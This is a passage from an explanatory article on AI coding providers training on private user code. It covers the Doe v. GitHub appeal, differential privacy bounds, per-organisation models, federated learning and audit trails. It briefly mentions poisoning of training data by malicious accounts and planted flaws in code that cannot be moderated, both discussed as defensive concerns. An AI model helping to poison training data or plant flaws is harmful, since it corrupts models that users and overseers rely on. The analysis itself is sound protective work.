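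If these records are complete and the drafts appear in none of them, the drafts didn't contribute to the model's proof. If the drafts do appear, the model may still have found its proof without them. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the drafts and repeat the search several times, because agents take a different path each time. If the original model solved the problem in four of five attempts and the retrained one in two, the difference could easily be chance. Each attempt might also cost millions of dollars.

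Proving influence might not give the mathematicians a legal claim either. Copyright doesn't protect a method of proof, and the terms for individual accounts permit training by default. The mathematicians stood to lose credit for being first, which academic custom protects better than any of the three legal interests does.

### What *Doe v. GitHub* has decided

No court has used the Codex dispute to clarify the law. The best-known lawsuit over AI coding tools concerns public code. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Ninth Circuit, 2026), anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, which was then an OpenAI code model rather than today's agent. The companies had trained the tools on millions of projects on GitHub. The programmers alleged that the tools reproduced their code without attribution.

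The programmers relied on section 1202(b) of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or licence terms. They did not allege copyright infringement itself, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders* reports. In 2024 the trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the DMCA claim because they had not identified a "single example of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work", according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*.

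The appeal court upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. It accepted that the programmers could sue, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But it held that when the tools write code, they create a new work that never contained the information, rather than removing information from a copy of an existing work.

The programmers also had a theory about inputs, that the violation occurs when the companies process code for training. The court declined to consider it because the programmers had forfeited it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that they hadn't given the court sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue it. Other plaintiffs can therefore still raise the theory.

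One claim in the case was still pending when the appeal court ruled. Mealey's *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case* reports that Tigar had refused to dismiss the allegation that the companies broke the open-source licences attached to the code. He had then paused the case during the appeal, which did not include that claim.

The court in *Doe v. GitHub* has not decided whether training on code infringes copyright, whether a word-for-word output does, or what a provider may do with private code. Its ruling that a risk of future injury can be enough to bring a case could help the delivery company a little. The DMCA claim would hardly help, because the company would be complaining that its formula got out, not that its name was missing.

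### Remedies and their costs

Each technical remedy blocks some of the leaks and leaves others open:

| Remedy | Word-for-word copying | Reuse of an idea | Exposure of logs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing secrets | Keys and passwords only | No | Partly, if done before storage | False alarms and damaged code |
| Differential privacy | Yes, within a limit | Yes, within a limit | No | A weaker model |
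| A model for each organisation | Only towards outsiders | Only towards outsiders | No | Less data, and more models to run |
| Training on users' machines | Not by itself | No | Largely | Small models and little oversight |
| Audit trail | No, but can help prove it | No, but can help prove it | No, and it adds a log | Storage and inspection |

A secret scanner can replace a key with a placeholder and leave the rest of the function useful for training. But if the function's purpose is to apply a confidential pricing formula, removing the formula leaves little for a model to learn. A provider that removed every confidential idea from private code would therefore have little left to train on.

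Differential privacy is the only remedy here that limits the influence of ideas as well as wording. It adds randomness to training, so that the result depends only slightly on any one contributor. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single user's data. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

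and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A small ε means strong protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. In practice, the training program caps the size of each contribution to an update and then adds random noise in proportion to the cap.

Suppose a model trained without Buckmaster's data would have had a 10% chance of finding the proof. With an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, his data could have raised that chance to at most 27%, because e¹ is about 2.7. The provider could give this guarantee without knowing what he had written. At an ε of 8, the factor is almost 3,000, so the guarantee would no longer place a useful limit on the chance of finding the proof.

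The guarantee also weakens when several people hold the same secret. With two users the factor is e², and the limit in the example rises to 74%. If 50 employees of the delivery company work on the pricing code, a guarantee for each individual gives the company practically no protection. The provider would have to treat the whole company as one contributor, which requires more noise. Differential privacy limits poisoning by a single malicious account in the same way, but with ten accounts at an ε of 1 the factor exceeds 22,000.

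Noise makes the model worse, especially at things it can learn from only a few users, such as how to use a rare library. Google trained VaultGemma (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, from scratch with an ε of 2 and found it about as capable as models trained without noise from five years earlier. Its guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than everything a user contributes, so a year of one user's drafts would have had much weaker protection. Fine-tuning a capable public model on private feedback should reduce its capability less, because only the feedback stage needs noise.

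A separate model for each organisation keeps what it learns away from competitors. The provider can freeze the shared weights and train a small add-on for each organisation, rather than copy the whole model. For a typical layer, the add-on may have less than 1% as many parameters as the layer itself. A company's coding habits may even be easier to learn this way, since nobody else's feedback contradicts them.

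The shortage of feedback is a bigger problem than storage. Tencent's programmers made an average of 273 completion requests a day, so a team of 50 at that rate would make 13,650 a day. If every request produced a suggestion and 1% of them concerned a particular library, the provider would need about 56 working days to collect the 7,700 reactions in the earlier example of a barely worthwhile suggestion. The team's feedback would not improve suggestions for other customers. A consultancy that works for two rival clients would still have to keep their projects apart within its own model.

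Training on users' own machines, known as federated learning, keeps raw code out of the provider's logs because each machine sends the server only its proposed change to the weights. But these changes can reveal parts of the code they came from, and the combined model can still memorise code. Protecting private code therefore also requires differential privacy and encryption that hides individual contributions.

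Model size limits where this can work. JetBrains' tiny ranking model would fit on any laptop. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a completion model with 4 billion parameters needs roughly 64 gigabytes, and Composer 2's base model is about 260 times as large. Moderation also suffers, because the provider can't see the code to check it for planted flaws.

An audit trail would have made the Codex dispute much easier to resolve, though it doesn't prevent leaks by itself. For each training example, the provider records the session it came from, every program or model that altered it, and the checkpoints that trained on it. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is no substitute because it describes datasets of trillions of tokens in general terms, so a user can't use it to trace a single session.

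Such a trail has to preserve the link that de-identification is meant to remove. The provider could replace each account number with a code and give the key to an outside auditor, who would use it only when a user asked for a check. The auditor would still need access to the training systems, since a provider could otherwise leave a dataset out. Deleting old sessions quickly leaves less for an attacker to steal, but it can remove the evidence a user needs. A provider could keep the history of each example after deleting its text, and let users supply their own copy of the disputed work.
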